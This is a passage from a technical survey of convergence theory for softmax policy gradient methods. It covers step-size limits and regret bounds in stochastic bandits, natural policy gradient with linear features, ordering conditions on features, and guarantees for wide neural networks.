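The proof is based on how often the learner draws each arm. By a standard result in probability, the learner draws an arm infinitely often exactly when the sum of that arm's probabilities over all rounds is infinite. If it draws an arm only finitely often, the arm's logit stays bounded, because each draw moves the logit by a bounded amount and the changes between draws are proportional to probabilities with a finite sum. The learner must therefore draw at least two arms infinitely often. If it drew only one arm infinitely often, every other arm's logit would stay bounded, and so would that arm's own. Every arm's probability would then stay above some positive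 minimum, so the learner would draw every arm infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

Suppose that the learner draws the best arm only finitely often. Let $i$ be the worst of the arms it draws infinitely often. The learner also draws a better arm than $i$ infinitely often, so the mean reward eventually stays above $r(i)$, and the logit of $i$ is bounded above. The best arm's logit is bounded below, so the ratio $\pi(i)/\pi(a^*)$ is bounded. But the probabilities of $i$ sum to infinity while those of $a^*$ have a finite sum, which is impossible if the ratio is bounded. The learner must therefore draw the best arm infinitely often, and a similar argument then eliminates the other arms one at a time, starting with the worst.

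The theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes. It shows that the average shortfall falls at a rate of $\log T/T$, but only after an unspecified time that varies from run to run. In simulations with four arms and a million rounds, all ten runs converged at step sizes of 1 and 10. One of the ten runs was still far from the optimum at the end when the step size was 100, and three were when it was 1,000. The successful runs with large steps ended much closer to the optimum than those with small steps.

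### What a step that is too large costs

Regret is the total reward a learner loses over $T$ rounds, on average, compared with drawing the best arm every time, so it includes the reward lost in stuck runs. A good bandit algorithm has regret proportional to $\log T$, while one that gets stuck for good with some fixed probability has regret proportional to $T$. Almost-sure convergence doesn't rule out regret that grows like $T^{0.8}$ or faster, because a few runs can stay stuck for a very long time before they recover.

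Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, settle most of the two-arm case. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the arms' mean rewards, let rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, and start from equal probabilities. If $\eta C_\eta<\Delta$, where $C_\eta$ is a number between 1 and $e^{2\eta}$, then

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\log(1+4\eta\Delta T)}{2\eta}+\frac{\Delta}{2\eta(\Delta-\eta C_\eta)}.$$

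The proof tracks the odds of choosing the worse arm, $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the better arm's probability. The reward gap $\Delta$ lowers these odds on average by an amount proportional to $\eta\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Noise raises them by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$, because equal steps in opposite directions do not cancel. For example, $e^{0.1}$ and $e^{-0.1}$ average to about 1.005, not 1. The odds fall on average if the step size is at least a little smaller than the gap.

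Over a million rounds, with a gap of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the bound is about 120, while choosing at random would lose 50,000. With a gap of 0.01 and a step size of 0.005, the bound is about 730, while choosing at random would lose 5,000.

If the step size exceeds about $\Delta$, there is a bandit on which regret grows like a power of $T$. In this bandit, the better arm gives a reward of $+1$ or $-1$ with mean $\Delta$, and the other arm always gives 0. A reward of 0 leaves the logits unchanged, so they move only when the learner draws the better arm. Once an unlucky streak has pushed that arm's probability below $1/(2T)$, the learner will probably not draw it again within $T$ rounds.

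A rough calculation shows how likely this is. Each loss widens the gap between the logits by nearly $2\eta$, so the learner gets stuck once losses outnumber wins by about $\log T/(2\eta)$. The chance that losses ever lead wins by $m$ is $\big(\frac{1-\Delta}{1+\Delta}\big)^m$, the classical formula for a gambler's ruin. Putting in the required lead gives

$$\Pr(\text{stuck})\approx T^{-\lambda/\eta},\qquad \lambda=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}\approx\Delta.$$

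A stuck run loses about $\Delta T$, so regret grows at least roughly like $T^{1-\lambda/\eta}$, which agrees with the theorem. With a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and a step size of 0.5, a run gets stuck after a lead of only about 15 losses, which happens in around 5% of runs. With a step size of 0.05, the lead must be about 145, which has a probability near $10^{-13}$. But if the gap is 0.01, regret at the same step size grows roughly like $T^{0.8}$.

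Baudry and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each step size, with a gap of 0.1 and noisy rewards on both arms. The table shows how many runs did worse than choosing at random.

| Step size | Worse than random after 5,000 rounds | Worse than random after 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 15.5% |

Most runs either succeeded quickly or were still failing at the end. The successful runs lost less reward when the step was larger, so an engineer who tunes the step size on a few runs could easily choose a size that sometimes fails badly.

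Choosing a safe step size requires a lower bound on the gap, which the learner does not have. With two arms and $T$ rounds, a step size of $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ works for any gap and keeps regret to order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. For a million rounds, that step size is about 0.004. Standard bandit algorithms such as upper confidence bound (UCB) avoid the problem by counting how often they try each arm.

### More arms require smaller steps

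The step size must also shrink as the number of arms $K$ grows. The best arm's logit changes in the same way whether it competes with one arm or with ninety-nine identical arms that have the same total probability, so with a fixed step size, the learner has less time to explore each alternative when there are more of them. Baudry and colleagues prove that regret can grow like a power of $T$ unless the step size is at most of order $1/K$, and they conjecture that the critical value is near $2\Delta/K$. When all suboptimal arms have the same gap, they prove logarithmic regret for step sizes up to roughly $2\Delta/(K+2)$.

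Unequal gaps bring back the problem of the good second choice. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a continuous-time approximation in which random noise pushes the logits around. On average, the best arm's lead over arm $a$, measured in logits, grows at the rate

$$\eta\big[\pi(a)\Delta_a+(\pi(a^*)-\pi(a))\,\delta\big],$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the gap between the two arms and $\delta$ is the policy's current shortfall. With exact gradients and equal starting probabilities, both terms are never negative, so the best arm stays ahead. With noise, it can fall slightly behind. If $\delta$ is large, the second term then widens the deficit.

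Lattimore's worst case has a best arm, a second arm that is worse by a small $\Delta$, and many arms that are worse by 1. While training eliminates the bad arms, $\delta$ is large, and noise determines which of the top two gets ahead. Training then amplifies that lead, so by the time the bad arms are gone, one of the top two has nearly all the probability. If the number of arms is at least a constant times $\log(T/\Delta)$, any step size between a constant times $\Delta^2$ (0.0001 for a gap of 0.01) and a constant over $K$ gives regret proportional to $T$. Lattimore suspects that three arms are too few to produce this failure.

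Lattimore also proves that regret is of order $K\log K\log T/\eta$ when the step is at most $\Delta^2/(8\log(2T^2))$. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), a follow-up by Lattimore, obtains the same order of regret for ordinary rounds, with a step of at most

$$\frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(KT)},$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest gaps between the best arm and a worse one. Several arms may tie for best. The follow-up also notes that Baudry and colleagues found a flaw in the 2023 proof of logarithmic regret, and that the corrected argument probably gives a power of $\log T$ instead.

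In July 2026, Jia and Ouyang's *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* proved logarithmic regret for step sizes proportional to $\Delta_{\min}/K$, which is close to the conjectured limit. The result assumes a single best arm. If rewards and baselines lie between 0 and 1, a step size of $\Delta_{\min}/(2K)$ is small enough. The paper also proves almost-sure convergence in the continuous-time model for any constant step size, provided no two arms tie.

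Jia and Ouyang's bound is consistent with Lattimore's worst case, where steps larger than a multiple of $\Delta^2$ fail, because the bound contains an additive constant that grows exponentially with the number of arms. Their proof tracks a weighted sum over every possible set of suboptimal arms, of which there are $2^{K-1}-1$. When the number of arms grows like $\log T$, as Lattimore's example requires, the constant can exceed the largest possible loss in $T$ rounds.

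The table compares the largest step sizes these theorems allow when rewards are between 0 and 1. The ten-arm entries use a largest gap of 1, except where all gaps are equal.

| Result | Setting | Smallest gap 0.1 | Smallest gap 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baudry and colleagues | two arms | about 0.094 | about 0.0099 |
| Baudry and colleagues | ten arms, equal gaps | about 0.016 | about 0.0017 |
| Jia and Ouyang | ten arms | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
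| Mei and colleagues | ten arms, no ties | $7.9\times10^{-6}$ | $7.9\times10^{-8}$ |
| Lattimore | ten arms, a million rounds | $5.2\times10^{-6}$ | $5.2\times10^{-8}$ |

Even with a permitted step size, the regret bound can be too large to be useful. For ten arms and a smallest gap of 0.1, Jia and Ouyang's additive constant is about $7\times10^{14}$, and for a gap of 0.01 it is about $5\times10^{24}$. Lattimore's bound grows much more slowly with the number of arms, but for a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds it is still about 60 million before its unspecified constant factor, while the learner cannot lose more than a million. Outside the two-arm case, these theorems mainly describe how regret grows over very long runs.

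Lattimore suggests that the step size could safely grow during training, because the danger is greatest before the policy starts to favor the best arm. But the learner cannot observe when this starts.

### Problems with many states

The bandit proofs do not carry over directly to MDPs. They rely on the best arm's logit never falling on average, which holds because that arm's reward is at least the policy's mean reward. In the left-right system, training can at first lower the correct action's logit. *Small steps no more* leaves the extension to general reinforcement learning open.

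Existing theorems for problems with many states usually apply to algorithms modified to control the noise. Their results are given as sample complexity, the number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Mei and colleagues list several. Ding and colleagues (2021) combined softmax training with an entropy bonus and shrinking steps, and the number of samples they needed grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2021) obtained the same growth by limiting the size of each gradient estimate and reducing its variance. Yuan and colleagues (2022) proved a rate of $1/\varepsilon^3$ under other assumptions. Cutting the error by a factor of ten therefore multiplies the samples needed by about 100 in the first two results and about 1,000 in the third.

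These rates describe only the dependence on $\varepsilon$. Global guarantees of this kind also assume good state coverage, which typically means that training can start in every state. Poor coverage increases the number of samples needed. Plain softmax training can still be slow with good coverage, since the exponential-time example had evenly spread starting states and exact gradients.

Mirror descent can also use samples if it collects enough of them before each update. Lan and colleagues proved a convergence rate of about $\log t/t$ for regularised mirror descent with growing batches. As Mei and colleagues point out, the proof requires batches that approximate the full gradient accurately, and a learner that receives one reward per update cannot get that accuracy. Large batches make early commitment less likely, because the learner tries more actions before it changes its policy. But to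 estimate every action's value in every state, it still has to reach each state and try each action there.

Without coverage, a learner that estimates the gradient from samples may have no gradient to follow. In the 602-state chain, a uniform policy would almost certainly never reach the reward. Until an episode reaches it, every return is zero, so without a baseline or a bonus, REINFORCE's estimated gradient is zero and the policy does not change.

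## What changes when actions and states share parameters?

The softmax convergence theorems described so far assume a separate logit for each state-action pair. When states and actions share parameters, gradient ascent can fail to reach the best policy even with exact gradients and good coverage.

The simplest policy with shared parameters is log-linear. Its logit for each state–action pair is $\theta\cdot\phi_{s,a}$, where $\phi_{s,a}$ is a fixed vector of $d$ features, so the policy has $d$ parameters however many states there are. The tabular softmax policy is the special case in which every pair has its own feature.

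### Natural policy gradient as a regression

In a table, NPG adds a multiple of each action's advantage to that action's logit. A log-linear policy usually can't do this, because raising one logit moves others. NPG instead takes the step that fits the advantages best. Let $\bar\phi_{s,a}$ be the features of a pair minus the policy's average features in that state, which for a log-linear policy equals $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$. The NPG direction is, up to a constant, the solution of a least-squares problem:

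$$w_\star\in\arg\min_w\;\mathbb E_{s\sim d,\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\big(A^\pi(s,a)-w\cdot\bar\phi_{s,a}\big)^2\Big].$$

This follows from setting the derivative to zero, which gives $\mathbb E[\bar\phi\bar\phi^\top]\,w=\mathbb E[\bar\phi A]$. The matrix on the left is the Fisher matrix $F$, and the right-hand side is $(1-\gamma)\nabla V$ by the policy gradient theorem, so $w_\star=(1-\gamma)F^\dagger\nabla V$.

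Sutton and colleagues called this kind of fit compatible function approximation. The errors of the best fit are uncorrelated with $\bar\phi$, so replacing the true advantages with the fitted ones in the policy gradient formula leaves the gradient unchanged.

In the one-parameter left-right system, the fit can lose the difference between states. The single feature is 1 for R and 0 for L in both states, so the fit has to use one number for R's advantage in both. Suppose half the episodes start in each state and the policy almost always plays L. It then spends 95% of its discounted time in the left state, where R has an advantage of $-1.9$, and 5% in the right state, where R has an advantage of $+1.1$. The best single number is the weighted average, $-1.75$, so NPG makes R less likely in both states and gets stuck playing L, as the ordinary gradient does.

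### Three sources of error

Agarwal and colleagues bound how far such methods can end up from any chosen comparison policy $\pi^*$, which may be an optimal one. Their clearest bound is for a variant, Q-NPG, that fits $Q$-values to the uncentred features. Let $\nu$ be the distribution from which training draws each episode's first state and first action. Let $B$ be the largest length of a feature vector and $W$ the largest update direction allowed. Write $H$ for the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a suitable step size and equal starting probabilities, the expected shortfall of the best policy met in $T$ steps is at most

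$$HBW\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal A|/T}\;+\;2\sqrt{H^3|\mathcal A|\,\kappa\,\epsilon_{\text{stat}}}\;+\;2\sqrt{H^3|\mathcal A|\,D\,\epsilon_{\text{approx}}}.$$

The first term is optimisation error. It shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, more slowly than the $1/T$ of the tabular NPG bound.

The second term is estimation error. It depends on $\epsilon_{\text{stat}}$, which is how much more mean squared error a fit from limited samples has than the best possible fit. With the simple regression method that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, the term shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$ when each fit uses $N$ samples, so halving the term takes sixteen times as many samples.

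The third term is approximation error. Here $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the mean squared error that remains in the best fit because no linear function of the features matches the $Q$-values exactly. More training or data does not reduce it.

The multipliers $\kappa$ and $D$ both account for the difference between the pairs that training sees and the pairs that matter for the comparison policy. Let $d^*$ be the distribution that draws states as the comparison policy visits them and actions uniformly. Then

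$$\kappa=\max_w\frac{\mathbb E_{d^*}[(w\cdot\phi)^2]}{\mathbb E_{\nu}[(w\cdot\phi)^2]},\qquad D=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}.$$

$D$ is the distribution mismatch coefficient, now for state–action pairs. $\kappa$ is a relative condition number, and it is often far smaller than $D$. The gap between an estimated fit and the best fit is a linear function of the features, so if it is small on the training pairs and these cover every direction of feature space, it must be small elsewhere too. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some choice of $\nu$ always makes $\kappa$ at most $d$, and that one can construct it from the features alone. The part of the $Q$-values that no linear function captures could lie entirely on pairs that are rare in training but that the comparison policy often visits, so its multiplier is the worst-case ratio, $D$. With ten features, a million states and uniform starts,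 $D$ could be as large as a million, while a well-chosen $\nu$ keeps $\kappa$ at ten or below.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that $D$ is a crude way to handle the shift. A more general version of their theorem uses transfer error, which is the error of the fit on the states the comparison policy visits. This error can be much smaller than in the worst case, but measuring it requires knowing which states that policy visits.

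The bound guarantees reaching the optimum only when the approximation error is zero. The error is zero for tables, and also for linear MDPs, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features and so every policy's $Q$-values are too. Elsewhere, the error must be very small for the bound to be useful. With two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$, and $D=1$, its lowest possible value, the third term is about 89 times the typical error of the fit. A typical error of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 10, makes that term 8.9, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. For the term to be no more than 0.1, the typical error would have to be about 0.001.

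These results cover NPG and its variants. Agarwal and colleagues did not settle whether ordinary softmax policy gradient reaches the best policy when the approximation error is zero.

### Four small bandits

Without any condition on the features, gradient ascent can fail badly even with one state. Chen and colleagues proved in 2019 that a log-linear policy can have exponentially many suboptimal local maxima. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a conference in 2023) argues that approximation error is the wrong quantity for ruling out such maxima. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) develops the argument with four bandit problems, the first two taken from the earlier paper.

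In a bandit, the feature matrix $\phi$ has one row per arm, and the approximation error is $\min_w\|\phi w-r\|_2$, the distance from the reward vector $r$ to the nearest vector the features can express. The table lists the rows of $\phi$ with the best arm first. The last column is for ordinary softmax training with exact gradients and a small enough constant step size.

| Example | Rows of the feature matrix | Rewards | Approximation error | Reaches the best arm from every start? |
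|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 14.2 | yes |
| 2 | (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (2, 0) | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 14.3 | no |
| 3 | (8, 0), (4, 2), (2, 0) | 12, 8, 3 | 0 | yes |
| 4 | (8, 0), (2, 5), (2, 1) | 12, 8, 4 | 0 | no |

Examples 1 and 2 differ only in that the two middle arms have swapped features. What the swap destroys is the possibility of ranking the arms correctly. In Example 1, the parameters $w=(-1,-1)$ give the arms scores of $2$, $1$, $-1$ and $-2$, in the same order as the rewards. In Example 2, any $w=(w_1,w_2)$ gives the scores

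$$-2w_2,\qquad w_2,\qquad -w_1,\qquad 2w_1.$$

The first score exceeds the second only if $w_2$ is negative, and the third exceeds the fourth only if $w_1$ is negative. Any $w$ that meets both conditions makes the second score negative and the third positive, which puts the second and third arms in the wrong order.

The policy class in Example 2 contains policies arbitrarily close to optimal, since making $w_2$ very negative puts nearly all the probability on the best arm. But training can move the other way. At a starting point of $\theta=(3,3)$, the policy picks the worst arm about 95% of the time, the second-best about 5%, and the best about six times in a million. The gradient raises $\theta_2$ because that favours the second-best arm over the worst, but this also lowers the best arm's score twice as fast. Lin and colleagues prove that once $\theta_2$ exceeds 1, it rises forever with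 any step size, so the best arm stays less than a twentieth as likely as the second-best.

Training can fail even when the rewards are exactly linear in the features, as they are in Example 4 with $w=(1.5,1)$. Training starts at $\theta=(-6,1)$, where the policy divides almost all its probability between the two worse arms. Moving probability from the worst arm to the middle one changes $\theta$ in the direction $(2,5)-(2,1)=(0,4)$. This raises the middle arm's score by 16 relative to the worst arm's and lowers the best arm's by 4. Training settles on the middle arm, which has reward 8. Mei and colleagues had already used another three-armed bandit to show that zero approximation error does not guarantee that softmax training succeeds, which Agarwal and colleagues had left as an open question.

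Both failures depend on an unfavourable start. If training in Examples 2 and 4 starts from equal probabilities, every update raises the best arm's odds against each of the others, and training reaches the best arm.

The comparison between Examples 1 and 2 is also weaker evidence than their nearly equal errors suggest, because adding the same number to every reward changes this measure of error without changing the problem or the softmax gradient. If we subtract the average reward of 7.5 from every arm, the error falls to 0.3 in Example 1 and 1.6 in Example 2, so Example 1, which always succeeds, has a much better fit. Examples 3 and 4 do not have this weakness, since both have a perfect fit. A large error can also be harmless. Suppose three arms have a single feature with values 3, 2 and 1, and rewards of 100, 1 and 0. The best straight-line fit, even with a free constant, misses by about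 40 in total distance, yet the gradient always raises the single parameter and the policy converges to the best arm from every starting point.

### Conditions on the features

Number the arms from best to worst and suppose that no two rewards are equal. For three arms, Lin and colleagues prove that softmax training with exact gradients reaches the best arm from every start under two conditions:

1. Some $w$ gives the arms scores in the same order as their rewards.
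2. $(\phi_2-\phi_3)\cdot(\phi_1-\phi_3)>0$.

The step size must also be below $4/(9R_{\max}\lambda)$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the rewards and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\phi\phi^\top$. The second condition rules out the failure in Example 4. When the policy gives the best arm almost no probability, the gradient points along $\phi_2-\phi_3$. The best arm's probability then rises relative to the worst arm's if the inner product of $\phi_2-\phi_3$ with the feature difference between the best and worst arms is positive, and falls if it is negative. This inner product is $(2,2)\cdot(6,0)=12$ in Example 3 and $(0,4)\cdot(6,-1)=-4$ in Example 4.

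In the proof, each update increases $w\cdot\theta$ by an amount proportional to the covariance, under the current policy, between the ordered scores and the rewards. This covariance is positive whenever the parameters are finite, so there is no finite stationary point, and the policy must converge to a single arm. It can't be the worst arm, because the mean reward starts above that arm's reward and never falls. If it were the second arm, the mean reward would have to approach $r(2)$ from below. But the second condition makes the best arm's odds against the worst arm grow without limit, so eventually nearly all the probability not on the second arm would belong to the best arm, which would lift the mean above $r(2)$. This contradiction rules out the second arm, so the policy must converge to the best one.

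With more arms, the condition covers every choice of arms $i$, $j$ and $k$ in which $i$ is better than both $j$ and $k$:

$$(\phi_i-\phi_j)\cdot(\phi_{a^*}-\phi_k)\ge0,$$

with strict inequality if $i$ is the best arm or if $j=k$. Whenever an update moves probability from a worse arm to a better one, the best arm must not lose ground to the arms that are worse than the one gaining. Tabular features satisfy this, and so does Example 1, where one of the products is exactly zero.

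These conditions replace an earlier one that proved insufficient. Mei and colleagues had stated that an order-preserving $w$ was enough if the features were "non-dominated", meaning that each arm's feature vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other arm's. The features $(0,-1)$, $(0.6,0.6)$ and $(1,0)$ with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 meet both requirements, but the inner product in the three-arm condition is $-0.2$, and training fails from some starting points. According to Lin and colleagues, Mei and colleagues found this counterexample themselves and repaired the proof for three arms. Lin and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same people, simplified the repair and extended it to any number of arms.

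Neither of the two three-arm conditions can be dropped. When the order is preserved but the inner product is negative, Lin and colleagues show how to construct a starting point from which training fails with any constant step size. They also give an example that satisfies the second condition but not the first, with features $(3,4)$, $(5,6)$ and $(1,2)$. The best arm's features are halfway between those of the other two, so its score is always the average of theirs and its probability can never exceed a third.

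The conditions still don't describe exactly when training works. Mei and colleagues give a six-armed bandit whose features cannot preserve the order of the rewards, but softmax training reached the best arm in their simulation. That was one run from one starting point, so it doesn't rule out failure from other starting points.

Training that is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy can still be slow. In Mei and colleagues' plot for Example 1, where the initial policy heavily favoured the worst arm, ordinary softmax training took millions of steps to get close to the best reward, while NPG needed fewer than a hundred.

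### What natural policy gradient needs instead

Mei and colleagues study a version of NPG that fits rewards $\hat r$ by least squares, giving every arm equal weight. Each update adds the same $\eta\hat r$ to the arms' scores, so the probability of the arm with the highest fitted reward approaches 1. This NPG therefore reaches the best arm from every start if and only if that arm has the highest fitted reward. The order of the other arms doesn't matter, and the shortfall shrinks exponentially.

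In Example 2 the fitted rewards are $4$, $-2$, $-1$ and $2$. The fit is terrible, but the best arm has the highest fitted value, so NPG succeeds where the ordinary gradient can fail. Apparently, NPG can also fail where the ordinary gradient succeeds. With the rows $(-1,0)$, $(0,-2)$, $(0,1)$ and $(2,0)$ and the same rewards, the fitted values are $-0.6$, $3.6$, $-1.8$ and $1.2$, and NPG settles on the second arm, which is not the best. Softmax training found the best arm in Mei and colleagues' simulation, but the corrected condition for many arms does not cover these features, so there is no proof behind this success.

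NPG fails here because it fits raw rewards with uncentred features. If we subtract 7.5 from every reward, the fitted values become $0.9$, $0.6$, $-0.3$ and $-1.8$, and the same algorithm succeeds. Subtracting a constant does not affect NPG with centred features and advantages, as in the regression above.

This version of NPG is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy if the approximation error is small enough. When every arm's fitted reward is off by less than half the gap between the two best arms' true rewards, the best arm still has the highest fitted reward. For ordinary softmax training, even a perfect fit does not guarantee reaching the optimal policy.

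### How far the results extend

Lin and colleagues extend their conditions to learners that see only the noisy reward of the arm they draw, and the tabular results for such learners carry over. With any constant step size, the learner converges to the best arm with probability one. If the step size is small enough, the bound on its expected shortfall shrinks like $1/T$, again with a constant that can be enormous. These results apply only to problems with one state.

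In an MDP, the $Q$-values take the place of the rewards, and they change as the policy changes. Mei and colleagues suggest that features which preserve the order of the *optimal* $Q$-values in every state may be enough for training to converge from near the optimum, because the current $Q$-values there are already in the right order. Far from the optimum, the current $Q$-values may be in the wrong order, as with crossing in the left-right system when the policy always plays L. Neither paper has a convergence theorem for more than one state.

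### One choice for several states

When several states share parameters, the policy may also have to make the same choice in states that need different ones. This can happen when engineers group similar states to save computation, when the system cannot tell states apart, or when several robots must each act only on what they can see. Bhandari and Russo's closure condition, under which policy iteration never leaves the policy class, usually fails in such problems.

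In May 2026, DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, traced some of the resulting local optima to a short-sightedness in the gradient itself. They use the one-parameter left-right system with $\gamma=0.8$ and 60% of episodes starting on the left. In terms of the rewards used earlier, its value is

$$V(\theta)=4.6-7.8\,\theta+12\,\theta^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the probability of R in both states. Always playing R is worth 8.8, but below $\theta=0.325$ the gradient leads to $\theta=0$ and a value of 4.6.

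When $\theta$ is tiny, a run that plays R once has probability of order $\theta$, and a run that plays it twice has probability of order $\theta^2$. The derivative at $\theta=0$ ignores terms of order $\theta^2$, so it reflects only the effect of playing R once and then going back to L. But R improves the result only when the system keeps playing it. From the left, playing R for one, two, three or four steps before going back to L is worth 3.2, 4.2, 4.9 or 5.5, compared with 5 for never playing it.

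### Holding a policy for $k$ steps

DeWeese and Qu change how the policy randomises by treating it as a probability distribution over deterministic policies, here "always L" and "always R". The system draws one of these, follows it for $k$ steps, then draws again. With $k=1$, the policy randomises in the ordinary way. With a larger $k$, even a tiny probability of "always R" produces runs of $k$ consecutive R's, so the gradient reflects their joint effect.

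In the example, the slope at $\theta=0$ is $-7.8$ for $k=1$, about $-1.1$ for $k=2$ and about $+1.1$ for $k=3$. The trap is gone at $k=3$, and gradient ascent reaches $\theta=1$. As $k$ grows further, the value approaches a straight line between the values of the two deterministic policies.

The general theorem assumes that training can use every distribution over the deterministic policies in the class. If no reward exceeds $g_{\max}$ in size, then at any stationary point that is not a local minimum of the value, a deterministic policy drawn from the distribution is on average within

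$$\frac{8\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,g_{\max}$$

of the best deterministic policy in the class. Projected gradient ascent gets there with an additional error that shrinks like $1/T$, given exact gradients and a smooth objective. The bound needs neither closure nor a near-optimal policy in the class, and it contains no mismatch coefficient.

The constant in the bound is loose. In the left-right example, the bound at $k=3$ is 41, though the two deterministic policies differ by only 4.2. The bound falls below 4.2 at $k=14$ and below 0.1 at $k=30$.

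The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. A system that distinguishes 20 situations and has 4 actions in each has more than a trillion deterministic policies, and the method in its basic form keeps a probability for each of them. The theorem covers the number of gradient steps but not the computation within each step. That computation increases with $k$, since the gradient requires the result of following a candidate policy for $k$ steps. In the limit of large $k$, the method evaluates every deterministic policy in full, which amounts to exhaustive search. DeWeese and Qu suggest that generative models could represent the distribution compactly, but they tested the method only on small examples.

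The comparison with deterministic policies also matters when a system cannot tell its states apart. Suppose a robot starts immediately to the left or right of its charger, with equal probability, and cannot tell which. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while moving the wrong way hits a wall and leaves the robot where it was. Always moving in the same direction succeeds half the time, so its value is 0.5. Choosing a direction at random at every step has a value of about 0.91 with $\gamma=0.9$. A policy with a value of only 0.5 would therefore meet a guarantee relative to the best deterministic policy.

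## Do any guarantees cover neural networks, and do large networks meet the conditions?

Neural networks share parameters among states and actions, as log-linear policies do, but training can also change their features. The main global guarantees are for idealised networks with a single hidden layer. Some proofs assume this layer is so wide that the features hardly change during training, while others assume it is infinitely wide and allow the features to change.

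### Very wide networks that stay near their starting weights

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, study a softmax policy whose logits come from the network

$$f(s,a)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m b_i\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is a vector of length 1 that describes the state and action, and $m$ is the width (the number of neurons). Each neuron's input weights $w_i$ start as a random vector of length about 1. Its output weight $b_i$ is set randomly to $+1$ or $-1$ and never changes. After each update, the algorithm projects the input weights back to within a total distance $R$ of their starting values.

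A neuron is active on an input if $w_i\cdot x$ is positive. If no neuron switched between active and inactive during training, $f$ would be a linear function of the weights, with features fixed by the random start. A wide network comes close to this because the permitted movement $R$ is spread over many neurons. With $R=10$ and a million neurons, the typical neuron moves by at most 0.01, so only neurons with $w_i\cdot x$ already near zero can switch. The network's output can still change by about 7, because the small changes add up. Researchers call this near-linear or "lazy" training. The theory of log-linear policies then applies approximately, with errors that shrink as the width grows.

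The algorithm is an actor–critic method, in which one network (the actor) sets the policy and another (the critic) estimates its $Q$-values. Each round has three steps:

1. Train the critic by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each state and action towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. The number of these inner steps is proportional to the width.
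2. Sample a batch of states and actions from the current policy, and estimate the policy gradient using the critic's values.
3. Update the actor with either a plain gradient step or an NPG step.

The actor and critic networks have the same architecture and the same random starting weights, so their features are almost identical. This makes the critic approximately compatible with the actor, as Sutton and colleagues define compatibility.

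With NPG steps, a wide enough network and large enough batches, the best policy found in $T$ updates has an expected shortfall of order $\log|\mathcal A|/((1-\gamma)\sqrt T)$. Wang and colleagues scale values by $1-\gamma$, so this shortfall is on the same scale as the rewards. The constants are large, so with four actions, $\gamma=0.9$, rewards of size at most 1 and $R$ close to 1, the leading term of their bound takes more than a million updates to fall below 0.1.

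### What the plain gradient reaches

For the plain gradient, Wang and colleagues prove only convergence to a stationary point. They then bound how bad such a point can be. Let $\pi$ be the policy there, with visits $d$, and let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy with visits $d^*$. The shortfall is at most proportional to the error with which the network can represent the function

$$\frac{d^*(s)}{d(s)}\Big(\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}-1\Big)$$

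as a change to its current logits. This function raises the logits of actions that the optimal policy takes more often. By the performance difference lemma, moving the logits in this direction raises the value at a rate proportional to the shortfall. At a stationary point no permitted direction raises the value, so if the network can represent this one, the shortfall must be zero.

The conditions for this are hard to meet for the policies that cause trouble in softmax training, although Wang and colleagues describe them as mild. In the three-armed bandit, the best arm's probability fell to about 0.4%, which makes the function about 250 for that arm. Representing a change that large would require an $R$ in the hundreds, and the width needed to reach a stationary point grows like $R^{18}$. Keeping the weights near their starting values also limits the logits, so for a fixed $R$, every action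 keeps some minimum probability and the policy can't become exactly deterministic, however wide the network is. The NPG version avoids this limit by multiplying the logits by a factor that grows during training.

### What the near-linear proofs assume

The proofs require that random features like those of the starting network can represent the $Q$-values of every policy with bounded coefficients. Otherwise, widening the network would not remove the critic's error. States and actions must also be spread out enough that few inputs lie near the boundary where a given neuron switches on.

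The NPG theorem also needs coverage. It assumes that a single constant bounds several ratios throughout training. One is the root-mean-square ratio of how often the optimal policy visits each state and action to how often the current policy does. In a bandit with one best arm, this ratio is $1/\sqrt{\pi(a^*)}$, which is 1,000 if the best arm has a probability of one in a million. Assuming a small bound therefore rules out the near-zero probabilities that a learner would have to escape from. Because the bound depends on the policies that training produces, engineers generally cannot check it before they start.

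### Neural PPO and TRPO

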